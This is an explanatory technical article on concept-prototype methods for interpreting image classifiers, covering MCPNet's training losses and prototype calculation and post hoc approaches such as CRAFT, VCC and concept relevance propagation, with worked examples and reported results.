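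## Training a classifier on prototypes from four stages

In those studies, researchers trained networks to name objects or places and then examined what their channels responded to. MCPNet instead shapes the channels during training. Wang and colleagues take a network pretrained on ImageNet, remove its final fully connected layer, and train it further to make groups of channels within a stage respond to different things and to make the pattern of responses across all four stages differ between classes. They calculate the prototypes from the feature maps, so the method adds no layers or trainable weights. On the three datasets, the classifier is at most one percentage point less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

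### Choosing the layers and cutting them into segments

Wang and colleagues chose four layers in each of three networks: ResNet-50; Inception v3, an older design whose blocks run filters of several sizes side by side; and ConvNeXt-tiny, a convolutional network from 2022. The table lists these layers, taken from their supplement, with the networks' standard channel counts. Dividing a layer's channel count by the segment size gives its number of prototypes.

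| Network | Layers used | Channels | Channels per segment | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | layer1 to layer4 | 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 32 | 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 120 |
| Inception v3 | Conv2d_4a_3x3, Mixed_6a, Mixed_7a, Mixed_7c | 192, 768, 1,280, 2,048 | 32 | 6 + 24 + 40 + 64 = 134 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | its four stages | 96, 192, 384, 768 | 16 | 6 + 12 + 24 + 48 = 90 |

By the receptive field formula, one position in layer 1, the first chosen layer, covers a region 23 pixels wide in Inception v3, 35 in ResNet-50 and 76 in ConvNeXt-tiny. A layer 1 prototype in ConvNeXt-tiny can therefore match a pattern about three times as wide as one in Inception v3 can, so what people see in the shallow prototypes of one network may not hold for another.

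The program cuts each feature map into segments of 32 neighbouring channels, so every grid position in a segment holds a vector of 32 numbers. Each segment yields one prototype. Later stages of ResNet-50 have more channels and therefore supply more prototypes: stage 1 supplies 8 of the 120 (7 percent), and stage 4 supplies 64 (53 percent). In a vision transformer, all layers have the same width, and the example training command for *MCPNet++* sets 24 prototypes at each of four layers.

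The grouping of channels into segments is arbitrary at the start of training. Shuffling a stage's channels, together with the weights attached to them, would change the segments but not the network's outputs. A segment can represent a single concept only if further training gives its 32 channels something in common. MCPNet therefore retrains the whole network instead of reading prototypes directly from the ImageNet weights.

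### Keeping the segments apart

Several segments could easily end up responding to the same thing. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues train the network to reduce the overlap between segments, which they measure with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA in 2019 for comparing the layers of neural networks.

CKA compares two segments by how they group a batch of pictures. For segment X, a table K records how similar each pair of pictures is, judging only by the values in X. A table L does the same for segment Y. If pictures that are similar in X are also similar in Y, CKA is close to 1. If similarity in X gives no information about similarity in Y, it is close to 0. For example, two segments that both separate orange animals from grey ones have a high CKA, even though they have no channel in common. A segment that separates orange from grey and one that separates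 snow from grass have a low CKA, provided that colour and background are unrelated in the batch. The formula is:

CKA(X, Y) = H(X, Y) / √(H(X, X) × H(Y, Y))

H is an estimate of statistical dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. For a batch of B pictures, MCPNet uses this version:

H(X, Y) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((B − 1)(B − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (B − 2)] / (B(B − 3))

K̃ and L̃ are the tables K and L with zeros on the diagonal, which excludes each picture's similarity to itself, and 1 is a column of ones. The term tr(K̃L̃) multiplies the two similarities for each pair of pictures and adds up the products. The other two terms correct for the general level of similarity in each table, so that unrelated segments score zero on average. Wang and colleagues use batches of 64 pictures, which contain 2,016 pairs. They don't specify how they calculate the similarities in the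 tables.

The CKA loss of a stage with M segments S₁ to S_M is:

L_CKA = 2 / (M(M − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ CKA(Sᵢ, Sⱼ), with i from 1 to M and j from i to M

This is the average CKA over all pairs of segments, plus a constant. The inner sum starts at j = i, so it also compares each segment with itself. That comparison always gives 1, so it doesn't affect training.

The conference version of *MCPNet* has index errors in both formulas. The denominator of CKA has H(X, Y) instead of H(X, X), and the loss compares Sᵢ with itself instead of with Sⱼ. If implemented as printed, that loss would be constant, so the network could learn nothing from it. The formulas above use the correct indices from the preprint.

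The conference version is useful for another reason, because it gives the mean CKA for each stage of a ResNet-50 on AWA2, with and without the loss:

| Stage | Segments | Pairs of segments | Mean CKA, baseline | Mean CKA with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 0.635 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 16 | 120 | 0.471 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 32 | 496 | 0.523 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 64 | 2,016 | 0.456 | 0.014 |

The average overlap falls to about a ninth in stage 1, a sixth in stage 2 and less than a thirtieth in stages 3 and 4. A low average can still include some duplicates. In stage 4, 28 pairs of identical segments would produce a mean of 0.014 if all the other pairs scored zero.

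A low CKA also doesn't mean that each segment represents one recognisable concept. A segment could respond to a mixture of orange fur and tree bark and still differ from all the others. The project page for *MCPNet++* acknowledges that the loss discourages redundancy without controlling what each segment learns. Two segments can also have a high CKA when they represent what a person would call different concepts, if those concepts usually occur together. For example, if most of the orange animals in a dataset are foxes with pointed ears, a segment for orange and a segment for pointed ears group the pictures in nearly the same way.

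The loss compares segments only within a stage, so a stage 4 segment can repeat a colour that stage 1 already covers. Moon and Shin (2025), in *MCPNet-CLL*, argue that MCPNet leaves the links between layers largely unconstrained, which produces fragmented or redundant hierarchies. They add a loss that pulls each prototype towards the most closely related prototype in the next layer.

### From a segment to a prototype

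For a 224-pixel picture, a stage 1 segment has 56 × 56 = 3,136 vectors. The AWA2 training set has about 28,000 pictures, so each stage 1 segment has about 88 million vectors in total. A stage 4 segment has 49 vectors per picture, or about 1.4 million in total.

MCPNet uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find a segment's concept prototype, the direction along which the segment's vectors vary most. It first builds a covariance matrix, a 32-by-32 table of how the channels vary together. The prototype is the eigenvector of this matrix with the largest eigenvalue. The matrix stays the same size however many vectors go into it, so one pass through the dataset is enough to build it.

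Standard PCA gives every vector the same weight. MCPNet weights each vector by its length, on the reasoning that long vectors, which come from positions where the segment's channels are strongly active, matter more. Wang and colleagues describe this weighting only in words. One natural way to write it is:

C = Σ wₙ (xₙ − μ)(xₙ − μ)ᵀ / Σ wₙ, with wₙ = ‖xₙ‖

Here xₙ is one of the vectors, ‖xₙ‖ is its length, and μ is the mean vector. The formula subtracts the mean, as is normal for a covariance matrix. But Wang and colleagues also describe the prototype as "analogous to the common ground among the feature vectors", which fits a calculation without the subtraction better. Without the subtraction, the prototype's direction usually lies close to the average vector, so it represents what the segment typically responds to. Subtracting the mean gives the direction in which the vectors differ most,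 such as an axis from grey to orange.

PCA does not determine the sign of a prototype, because if v is a principal direction, −v is one too. For an axis from grey to orange, one sign gives a prototype for orange and the other a prototype for grey. Neither the paper nor its supplement explains how MCPNet fixes the sign. A simple rule would be to choose the sign that gives most vectors a positive similarity to the prototype. Some rule is necessary because the program recalculates all prototypes after every epoch (one pass through the training dataset), and a prototype could otherwise switch from orange to grey between two epochs.

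### From a prototype to a response

To find how strongly a picture matches a prototype P, MCPNet calculates the cosine similarity between P and the segment's vector x at every grid position. It keeps the highest value and rescales it from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1:

response = (1 + max [P · x / (‖P‖ ‖x‖)]) / 2

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An invented example has a segment with only two channels and a prototype that points in the direction (2, 1). A position with the values (4, 2) has a cosine of 1 and gives a response of 1. A position with the values (0, 3) has a cosine of 0.45 and would give a response of 0.72 if it were the best match in the picture.

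A poor match therefore still gets a fairly high response. In ResNet-50 this is partly because each stage ends by replacing negative values with zero, so its vectors have no negative entries. If the prototype has none either, the cosine cannot be negative and the response cannot fall below 0.5. A response of 0.6 in such a network could mean that the concept is practically absent.

The cosine also ignores the vector's length, although length affected the prototype when MCPNet calculated it. The values (0.04, 0.02) match the prototype in the example as well as (4, 2) do. The best match in a picture can therefore be a position where the segment's channels are barely active, such as a patch of blurred background.

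The effect of taking the maximum depends on depth, because the maximum is over 3,136 positions for a stage 1 prototype and 49 for a stage 4 prototype. A stage 1 prototype for orange may match a patch somewhere in most photographs, perhaps on a flower or a fallen leaf, and that patch counts as much as a coat of orange fur. Shallow responses may then differ less between classes than the animals' colours do. Training can counteract this by changing the stage 1 filters so that the responses distinguish the classes better.

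### Comparing a picture with the classes

The 120 responses to a picture form its MCP distribution. MCPNet uses the average distribution of all training pictures in a class as the reference for that class. For the 50 kinds of animal in AWA2, the references contain 50 × 120 = 6,000 numbers. The fully connected layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 would have 102,400 trained weights for the same task.

The entries of a probability distribution must add up to 1, but 120 responses between 0 and 1 normally add up to far more. The paper and its supplement don't specify how MCPNet turns the responses into a distribution. The simplest way is to divide each response by the sum of all 120. A stage's share would then depend mostly on how many prototypes it has, and stage 1 would account for about 7 percent of the distribution. If the program instead normalized each stage separately and weighted the four stages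 equally, stage 1 would account for 25 percent. This choice affects how much colour can influence a decision, so anyone who wants to reproduce MCPNet has to look it up in the authors' code, along with the rule for the sign.

For a new picture, MCPNet measures the distance to each class reference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a picture's distribution p and a class reference q, with m = (p + q) / 2 as the midpoint between them, it is:

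J(p, q) = ½ Σ pₖ log(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log(qₖ / mₖ)

The sums run over the prototypes k. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. MCPNet assigns the picture to the class with the smallest divergence.

The two terms for a prototype k always add up to zero or more, and their sum is zero only when pₖ = qₖ. The distance between a picture and a class is therefore the sum of 120 non-negative contributions, one for each prototype. No fully connected layer reweights them afterwards, so they account for the whole comparison.

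Using averages makes it easy to add a class, because this takes only a few pictures and no further training. Wang and colleagues tested this with five pictures per class. But each class has only one reference. In many bird species, males and females have different plumage, and their average may describe neither sex well. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, so it can represent both.

### The class loss and the training schedule

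To make the classes differ in their distributions, Wang and colleagues use a second loss, the class-aware concept distribution (CCD) loss. For a picture with distribution D, it is:

L_CCD = J(D, D_own) + Σ max(m − J(D, D_c), 0)

D_own is the reference of the picture's own class, and the sum runs over the references D_c of all other classes. Here m is now a fixed margin. The first term pulls the picture towards its own class. Alone, it would allow a useless solution in which all pictures have the same distribution and every distance is zero. The sum prevents this by penalising other classes only when they are closer to the picture than the margin.

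The margin is 0.01 for ResNet-50 and Inception v3 and 0.05 for ConvNeXt-tiny. These margins are small compared with the maximum divergence of 0.69, but the divergence grows slowly at first. When the entries of two distributions differ by a modest fraction δ, the divergence is about δ²/8. If the logarithms are natural and the responses add up to 1, a margin of 0.01 corresponds to entries that typically differ by about 28 percent.

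The total loss adds the CKA losses of the four stages to the CCD losses of the pictures:

L = Σ L_CKA + λ Σ L_CCD

The factor λ is 100, because the values of the CCD loss are much smaller than those of the CKA loss.

According to the supplement, training runs as follows:

1. Load the ImageNet weights and remove the fully connected layer.
2. Calculate all prototypes from the training pictures, then the reference of each class.
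3. Go through the training pictures in batches. For each batch, calculate both losses and adjust the network's weights.
4. At the end of the epoch, recalculate the prototypes and the class references, and start the next epoch.

ResNet-50 and Inception v3 train for 100 epochs with the Adam optimiser and a weight decay of 0.0001. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, starts at 0.0001 and falls by a factor of 10 every 40 epochs. ConvNeXt-tiny also trains for 100 epochs, using its official training code.

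According to its project page, *MCPNet* recalculates prototypes and references only once per epoch to save time. On AWA2 an epoch has about 440 batches, so towards its end the program compares new feature maps with prototypes computed several hundred weight updates earlier. This should matter most in the early epochs, when the learning rate is highest.

The CCD loss also acts directly on stage 1, whereas in an ordinary ResNet-50 the loss reaches stage 1 only through the later stages. This is a reason to expect shallow features that help separate classes. A stage 1 prototype in MCPNet can therefore differ from what stage 1 encodes in an ordinary network, so studies of ordinary networks are only a rough guide to it.

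### Fox or wolf: an invented example

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a shallow response can decide the result. Suppose a network has one stage 1 prototype for orange fur and two stage 4 prototypes for heads, A and B. Each distribution below adds up to 1, and the last two columns give each prototype's contribution to the divergence in nats.

| Prototype | Picture | Fox reference | Wolf reference | Contribution to distance from fox | Contribution to distance from wolf |
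|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange fur | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0170 |
| Head A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.0050 | 0.0105 |
| Head B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.0036 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0086 | 0.0276 |

The first entry in the last column comes from the picture's 0.40 and the wolf's 0.20, whose midpoint is 0.30. The formula gives ½ × 0.40 × log(0.40/0.30) + ½ × 0.20 × log(0.20/0.30) = 0.0170. The same formula gives the other entries, and the total differs slightly from their sum because the entries are rounded. The divergence is smaller for the fox (about 0.009) than for the wolf (about 0.028), so the answer is fox. Most of the difference comes from orange fur.

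If we remove the colour prototype and rescale the two remaining entries to add up to 1 again, the picture becomes (0.50, 0.50), the fox (0.33, 0.67) and the wolf (0.60, 0.40). The divergence is now about 0.014 for the fox and 0.005 for the wolf, so the answer changes to wolf.

This result depends on the rescaling. If the row for orange fur is deleted without rescaling the rest, the remaining contributions add up to 0.0086 for the fox and 0.0106 for the wolf, and the fox stays narrowly ahead. Because the entries of a distribution have a fixed total, a smaller entry for orange leaves more for the two heads: 80 percent for the wolf and 60 percent for the fox. The entries for the heads therefore carry some information about colour. If MCPNet divides the responses by their sum, as this example assumes, a researcher who removes stage 1 to measure its influence has to decide how to treat the remaining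 entries.

The example also shows why the strength of a response is a poor measure of its importance. The supplement to *MCPNet* proposes using a prototype's strength in the picture as the measure of its importance for a prediction. Heads A and B both have a strength of 0.30 here, but A favours the fox, by 0.0105 − 0.0050 = 0.0055, and B favours the wolf by 0.0034. Comparing the contributions to the two divergences is a better way to explain why the network chose one class over another. A weak response can also matter if one class normally has a strong response there and the other does not. The supplement accounts for this when it explains whole classes, treating both high and low responses as information about which concepts are present or absent.

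With the same numbers and a margin of 0.01, the CCD loss for a picture of a fox is 0.0086, the distance to the fox reference. The wolf reference adds nothing because it is beyond the margin. For a picture of a wolf, the loss is 0.0276 for the distance to the wolf reference plus 0.0014 because the fox reference is too close, which makes 0.0290. With λ = 100, these losses add 0.86 and 2.90 to the total loss.

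In the real network, the effect of a single colour prototype is probably much smaller. ResNet-50 has 120 entries, not three, and the wolf's entries of 0.20 and 0.48 differ by a factor of 2.4, which is impossible if all responses lie between 0.5 and 1. The project page for MCPNet++, which replaces the CCD loss with a contrastive one and randomly drops whole layers during training, does show a similar real case. The network mistook a wolf for a fox, but classified it as a wolf after an edit turned the fur grey. This confirms that the network used the colour of the fur in this picture, but not at which stage, since changing the input's colour alters all four feature maps.

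### What the losses and the segment size contribute

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Caltech101 with each loss alone and with both together.

| Losses | Accuracy on Caltech101 |
|---|---|
| CKA loss only | 44.85% |
| CCD loss only | 94.21% |
| Both | 93.88% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 94.21% |

The CCD loss does not improve accuracy over the baseline on this dataset. Wang and colleagues write that it improves accuracy, but their tables give 94.21 percent for both.

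With the CKA loss alone, the class labels don't affect the weights and are used only to sort the pictures for the class averages. Accuracy is low, but always guessing the largest of the 101 categories would be right only about 9 percent of the time, so the ImageNet features still distinguish many categories after training that only separated the segments. It is unclear whether the CKA loss helped or harmed, because the comparison has no version with neither loss.

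Adding the CKA loss to the CCD loss lowers accuracy by 0.33 percentage points, or about eight of the roughly 2,290 test pictures. A small drop is plausible because the two losses conflict to some extent. The CCD loss rewards every segment for separating the classes, but segments that all separate the same classes group the pictures in similar ways, which the CKA loss penalises. In return, the network learns fewer duplicate prototypes. Whether that justifies the small drop in accuracy depends on how much one values the explanation.

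The size of the segments matters less than one might expect. Smaller segments produce more prototypes, each of which summarises fewer channels.

| Channels per segment | Prototypes in ResNet-50 | AWA2 | Caltech101 | CUB-200-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 120 | 93.92% | 93.88% | 80.15% |
| 16 | 240 | 93.95% | 93.79% | 80.19% |
| 8 | 480 | 93.58% | 93.51% | 81.22% |

On AWA2 and Caltech101, using four times as many prototypes lowers accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. On the bird pictures, it raises accuracy by 1.07 points, or about 62 of the 5,794 test pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that more segments better capture the fine differences between species. This is plausible, but the table gives a single figure for each setting and doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. Going from 120 to 240 prototypes added only 0.04 points, or two or three pictures,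 so the number of prototypes alone doesn't explain the gain very convincingly. Anyone who wants to understand the bird classifier with 8 channels per segment also has to look through 480 prototypes, 256 of them from stage 4.

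## Extracting prototypes from a network that is already trained

MCPNet requires retraining the network. Often this is not an option, because the training pictures are private or the question is about a particular model already in use. In that case, researchers extract prototypes from the network as it stands. They pick some layers, run pictures through the network and collect the vectors at the grid positions. An algorithm then sorts the vectors into groups or splits them into components, and each group or component becomes a prototype. These algorithms find patterns that are common in the vectors, but the classifier may not use them. Researchers still have to measure how much each prototype affects the output and how prototypes in different layers depend on one another.

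### Choosing layers and collecting vectors

There is no established rule for choosing the layers. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) extracts concepts from whichever layers the user selects and lists the lack of a rule as a limitation. In ResNet-50, it makes sense to use the outputs of whole blocks, because everything that reaches later layers passes through them. Inside a block, part of the signal bypasses the filters along the skip connection. Using every block is slow, though. On one graphics processor, VCC took an average of 15 minutes per class for four layers and 36 hours for all layers. At that rate, the 50 animal classes in AWA2 would take about half a day with four layers and 75 days with all of them.

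The choice of pictures also matters. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses all the pictures that the model assigned to a class, including the ones it got wrong, because using only correctly classified pictures would hide the model's errors.

The amount of data depends heavily on the stage. The table shows what 1,000 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels produce in ResNet-50.

| Stage | Vectors per picture | Vectors from 1,000 pictures | Numbers per vector | Numbers in total |
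|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,136 | 3.1 million | 256 | 803 million |
| 2 | 784 | 784,000 | 512 | 401 million |
| 3 | 196 | 196,000 | 1,024 | 201 million |
| 4 | 49 | 49,000 | 2,048 | 100 million |

MCPNet needs only one pass through the vectors, but clustering and factorisation need many, so people usually work with a sample at the shallow stages. Neighbouring vectors at stage 1 are largely redundant because their 35-pixel fields lie 4 pixels apart and share 31 of 35 columns. Picking 49 random positions per picture reduces stage 1 to as many vectors as stage 4, but leaves few vectors for small details. If an eye occupies 4 of the 3,136 positions, the sample includes one of them in about one picture in 16. A thousand pictures then supply about 60 eye vectors among 49,000, which a clustering algorithm can easily merge into a larger group.

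CRAFT and VCC reduce the number of vectors by averaging. They cut each picture into crops or segments, enlarge each piece to the network's input size and run it through the network. They then average the feature map, so each piece gives one vector at any stage. Averaging loses the exact position of a pattern, and enlarging changes its scale. If a crop half as wide as the picture fills the input, a stage 1 position covers about 17 pixels of the original instead of 35. A prototype found this way may therefore respond to different details in a full picture.

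### Clustering: how many prototypes?

The simplest way to group vectors is k-means. It starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The final centres are the prototypes. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) applied k-means to vectors from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, separately for six kinds of vehicle. They sampled the vectors at random positions and scaled each one to length 1, so that only its direction counted. This scaling was essential, which suggests that a vector's direction carries most of the visual information. MCPNet's cosine similarity also ignores length.

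To test whether the clusters correspond to parts, they used each centre as a detector. A position counted as a detection if its vector lay close enough to the centre, and a detection was correct if it fell within 56 pixels of a point that people had marked, such as a wheel or a headlight. They report the result for the best cluster for each kind of point. The table gives average precision on cars, in percent. Pool4 and pool5 are the outputs of the last two pooling steps in VGG-16, with receptive fields of 100 and 212 pixels.

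| Detector | Wheel | Windscreen | Headlight | Rear light | Mean of 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single channel, pool4 | 86 | 44 | 38 | 19 | 38 |
| 64 clusters, pool4 | 93 | 47 | 29 | 17 | 40 |
| 256 clusters, pool4 | 94 | 47 | 54 | 31 | 45 |
| 512 clusters, pool4 | 94 | 51 | 53 | 36 | 48 |
| 512 clusters merged into 176, pool4 | 92 | 51 | 41 | 36 | 45 |
| Clusters in pool5 | 83 | 61 | 55 | 29 | 47 |
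| Classifier trained on marked points | 97 | 65 | 76 | 45 | 58 |

Clusters beat single channels even though pool4 has 512 channels to pick the best from and the merged set has only 176 clusters. Bau and colleagues found that most detectors disappeared when they mixed the channels at random. Mixtures that follow the data evidently do better than both single channels and random mixtures.

The right number of clusters depends on which part one wants to detect. For wheels, 64 clusters work almost as well as 512. Headlights and rear lights need more, and merging similar clusters lowered headlight detection by 12 points. A prototype set can therefore look complete because it covers the large parts, yet lack the small ones.

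Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that pool4 suits small parts and pool5 suits large ones, while the patches in pool3 are too small for most parts. The results for wheels and windscreens fit this conclusion. The headlight result seems to contradict it, with 55 percent in pool5 and 41 percent in pool4, but pool4 reaches 53 percent without merging. The average difference between the two layers is smaller than the difference between using 64 and 512 clusters in pool4. Anyone who compares layers should therefore try several numbers of clusters in each, because the effect of a poor choice may otherwise look like an effect of depth.

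A cluster also rarely matches exactly one part. With more detailed labels, most clusters responded to one to three similar-looking parts, such as the side window and the front window of a car. Others responded to the background, such as sky behind aeroplanes or railway tracks under trains. Many clusters depended on the viewpoint. When the researchers tested each point only on cars seen from its most favourable side, the mean rose from 45 to 67.

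### Factorising, and stepping back a layer

K-means puts each vector in a single group. That is a poor fit for a deep layer, where one position may cover both a bird's feathers and the branch beneath it. CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead, which describes each vector as a sum of several patterns:

A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W

Each row of A is the averaged vector of one crop. The columns of W are the concepts, and U lists how much of each concept every crop contains. The algorithm looks for the U and W that minimise the squared error. In an invented example with three channels and two concepts, feathers are (2, 1, 0) and wood is (0, 1, 3). A crop with the vector (2, 2, 3) contains one unit of each. K-means with the same two patterns as centres would assign the crop to wood alone, because that centre is nearer.

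Because the amounts cannot be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out. The constraint also fixes the sign of each concept, which the principal component analysis in MCPNet leaves open. However, several factorisations can fit the same data about equally well, so it is worth repeating the calculation from different starting values and trusting the concepts that recur.

NMF requires feature maps without negative values. The stage outputs of ResNet-50 meet this condition, but those of ConvNeXt can be negative. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the method in the same form, with the same requirement.

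CRAFT is distinctive in returning to an earlier layer when a concept is hard to understand. Fel and colleagues argue that a network gradually merges everything in one class, so distinct concepts blend together near the output. To separate these concepts, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops with the highest amounts of the unclear concept, collects their vectors at an earlier layer, and factorises again to obtain sub-concepts. The user can repeat this at still earlier layers, processing only a selected part of the data each time.

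In a test of this step, 36 machine learning experts and 37 lay people saw five crops and had to pick the one that came from a different concept. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. With sub-concepts, the experts' accuracy rose from 70 to 75 percent, which could easily be chance, and the lay people's rose from 61 to 67 percent, which was just statistically significant. In another test, participants saw a crop and chose which group it fitted better. They chose the sub-concept over the larger concept it came from about three quarters of the time.

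These results show that splitting a concept makes it somewhat more coherent. They don't show that the earlier layer is the reason, since a smaller group of similar crops would probably look more uniform even if it came from the same layer as the concept. They also don't show that the network builds the concept out of its sub-concepts, because anything the concept's crops have in common at the earlier layer, such as a green background, can turn up as a sub-concept.

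### Scoring importance

Both k-means and NMF favour patterns that account for much of the variation in the vectors. If the brightness of the background varies a lot, it will get a prototype even if the later layers cancel it out. CRAFT therefore scores each concept by how much the output changes when the amount of that concept changes. The program multiplies the amounts in U by random factors between 0 and 1, rebuilds the vectors, and passes them through the rest of the network. It then calculates the total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

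Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Y is the class score, and M₋ᵢ stands for the factors of all concepts except concept i. The program holds M₋ᵢ fixed, varies the factor of concept i, and measures the variance of the score. It then averages this variance over many settings of M₋ᵢ and divides by the total variance of the score. If a class score were 3M₁ + M₂, the first concept would have an index of 0.9, the second 0.1, and any other concept 0. Each index includes the concept's interactions with other concepts, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

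The TCAV score instead uses the gradient, which describes only very small changes and becomes noisier with distance from the output, so the score is least dependable for shallow layers. Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance on more than 100,000 pictures and found that the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. However, the Sobol index describes only the rebuilt vectors, so anything the factorisation failed to capture has no score. Comparing the network's outputs on the original and rebuilt vectors shows how large that missing part is.

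### Linking concepts across layers

CRAFT finds sub-concepts in earlier layers but does not measure how much they contribute to the deeper concept. VCC adds this measurement. For one class, it works as follows:

1. Run 50 pictures through the network. At the deepest chosen layer, cluster the vectors within each picture to divide it into segments. At the next earlier layer, divide each of these segments further, and continue down to the shallowest layer.
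2. Cut out each segment, set everything around it to zero, and run it through the network again to get its average vector.
3. At each layer, sort these vectors into 25 clusters with k-means and discard the clusters with too few members. The remaining centres are the concepts.
4. For each pair of concepts in different layers, calculate the weight of the link between them.

For the weight, Kowal and colleagues adapt TCAV by replacing the class score with the distance to a deep concept. They train a linear classifier to obtain a direction v for the shallow concept. For each segment x of the deep concept, they calculate whether moving the shallow layer's values along v would bring the deep vector closer to the concept's centre q:

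S(x) = −∇‖f(x) − q‖ · v

Here f(x) is the segment's vector at the deep layer, and the gradient is with respect to the shallow layer's values. The formula in the paper has no minus sign, so a positive value there would mean that the vector moves away from the centre, which contradicts the paper's explanation. The weight of a link is the share of segments with a positive S. Like a TCAV score, it reflects how consistent an influence is more than how large it is. The researchers discard links whose weights they cannot distinguish from those of random pictures.

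For ResNet-50, they report these averages. The concept counts and link weights come from 50 ImageNet classes.

| Stage | Concepts per class | Segment size, share of picture | Weight of links to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 4.2% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 11.9% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 23.9% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 47.9% | 0.92 |

VCC's number of concepts falls with depth, whereas MCPNet's number of prototypes rises from 8 to 64. These trends are compatible because VCC counts the concepts of one class at a time. At stage 1, the classes share many colours and textures, so the lists for different classes would overlap. At stage 4, most classes have two or three concepts of their own, typically the object and its surroundings. The counts also depend on the rule for discarding clusters, which differs from layer to layer. The growth in segment size with depth is not evidence of what the layers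 encode, because VCC makes the shallow segments by cutting up the deep ones.

To check that the concepts matter, Kowal and colleagues subtracted one concept direction, chosen at random, at each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. This comparison is lenient because a random direction may have little to do with anything the network computes. A harder test would be to subtract concepts that belong to other classes.

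VCC can also suggest where an error began. In one example, a ResNet-50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw. The segments with the wheel and handlebar matched tricycle concepts, but from stage 2 onwards the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts. The hood is a plausible cause, and a simple check would be to cover it and classify the picture again.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, trace links for a single picture. Their method, CRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of a class and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit j passes its relevance R to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

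R(i ← j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The contribution zᵢⱼ of input i to unit j is the input's value times its weight, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j. If an input contributes 6 of a total of 10 and the unit has a relevance of 5, the input receives a relevance of 3. CRP adds a filter at a chosen layer, where it keeps the relevance of one channel and sets that of all others to zero before continuing backwards. The result shows which earlier channels and pixels contributed to that channel.

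In one example, they trace what activates channel 102 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which they call "animal on branch", for a picture of a bee-eater. The main contributors in the two preceding layers include channels they describe as horizontal wood, brown and knobby surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. In this picture, the channel responds to feather, thread or fur patterns together with horizontal structures. This description is more informative than the name because it suggests that feathers above a horizontal rail might also activate the channel. The example covers one picture and only the last three convolutional layers, all of which have receptive fields of at least 132 pixels. It shows how a deep concept arises from other deep concepts, and tracing it back to simple colours and edges would take many more steps.

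CRP also shows a weakness of clustering by activation, which can merge channels that respond alike even when some count as evidence for a class and others against it. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels in another VGG-16 that respond to buttons and keys in much the same places. When they traced the class "remote control", the channels for round buttons counted in favour of it and the channel for keyboard keys counted against it. For "laptop", it was nearly the reverse.

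### Typical patterns of use

Prototypes can also be built from relevance scores. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) calculates how relevant each channel of a layer was to the prediction for every training picture of a class. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to these scores, which describes the pictures as a few overlapping clouds of points, each with its own centre and spread. Each centre is a prototype that represents a typical way of recognising the class, rather than a part or concept. People view each prototype through the training picture nearest to it.

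A network's prototypes for hens separate brown, white and black birds, whereas MCPNet's single average per class would blend them. Comparing a new picture with its nearest prototype shows which channels the network used more or less than usual. For one picture of a flamingo, relevance was unusually high for water and unusually low for red.

To compare relevance with plain activation, Dreyer and colleagues took eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and assigned new pictures to the nearest prototype. In ResNet-18, 66.5 percent of the pictures were assigned to the right class using relevance and 41.6 percent using average activation, compared with 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Part of this lead arises because a relevance vector is calculated for a particular class and so already contains information about it. K-means on the same relevance vectors reached 62.8 percent, so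 the choice of vectors mattered much more than the choice of grouping algorithm. Using more prototypes per class described the pictures better, but the prototypes varied more when the researchers changed the training data.

These scores are averages over several layers. Later layers generally did better, so the approach is better suited to describing how a network uses its deep concepts than its shallow ones. The difference is plausible if related animals share most of their shallow features.

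### Leaving the model alone or retraining it

Post hoc extraction explains the model that people use. A classifier retrained as an MCPNet has new weights and may make different errors, so its prototypes can't show what the original relied on. Achtibat and colleagues found that a standard VGG-16 used a channel for faint white lettering to recognise safes, mops and can openers, because many ImageNet pictures of these things carry a watermark. The same channel helps to recognise a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, so deleting it could do harm. Extraction also takes little computation to repeat with other layers or another number of prototypes, and it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

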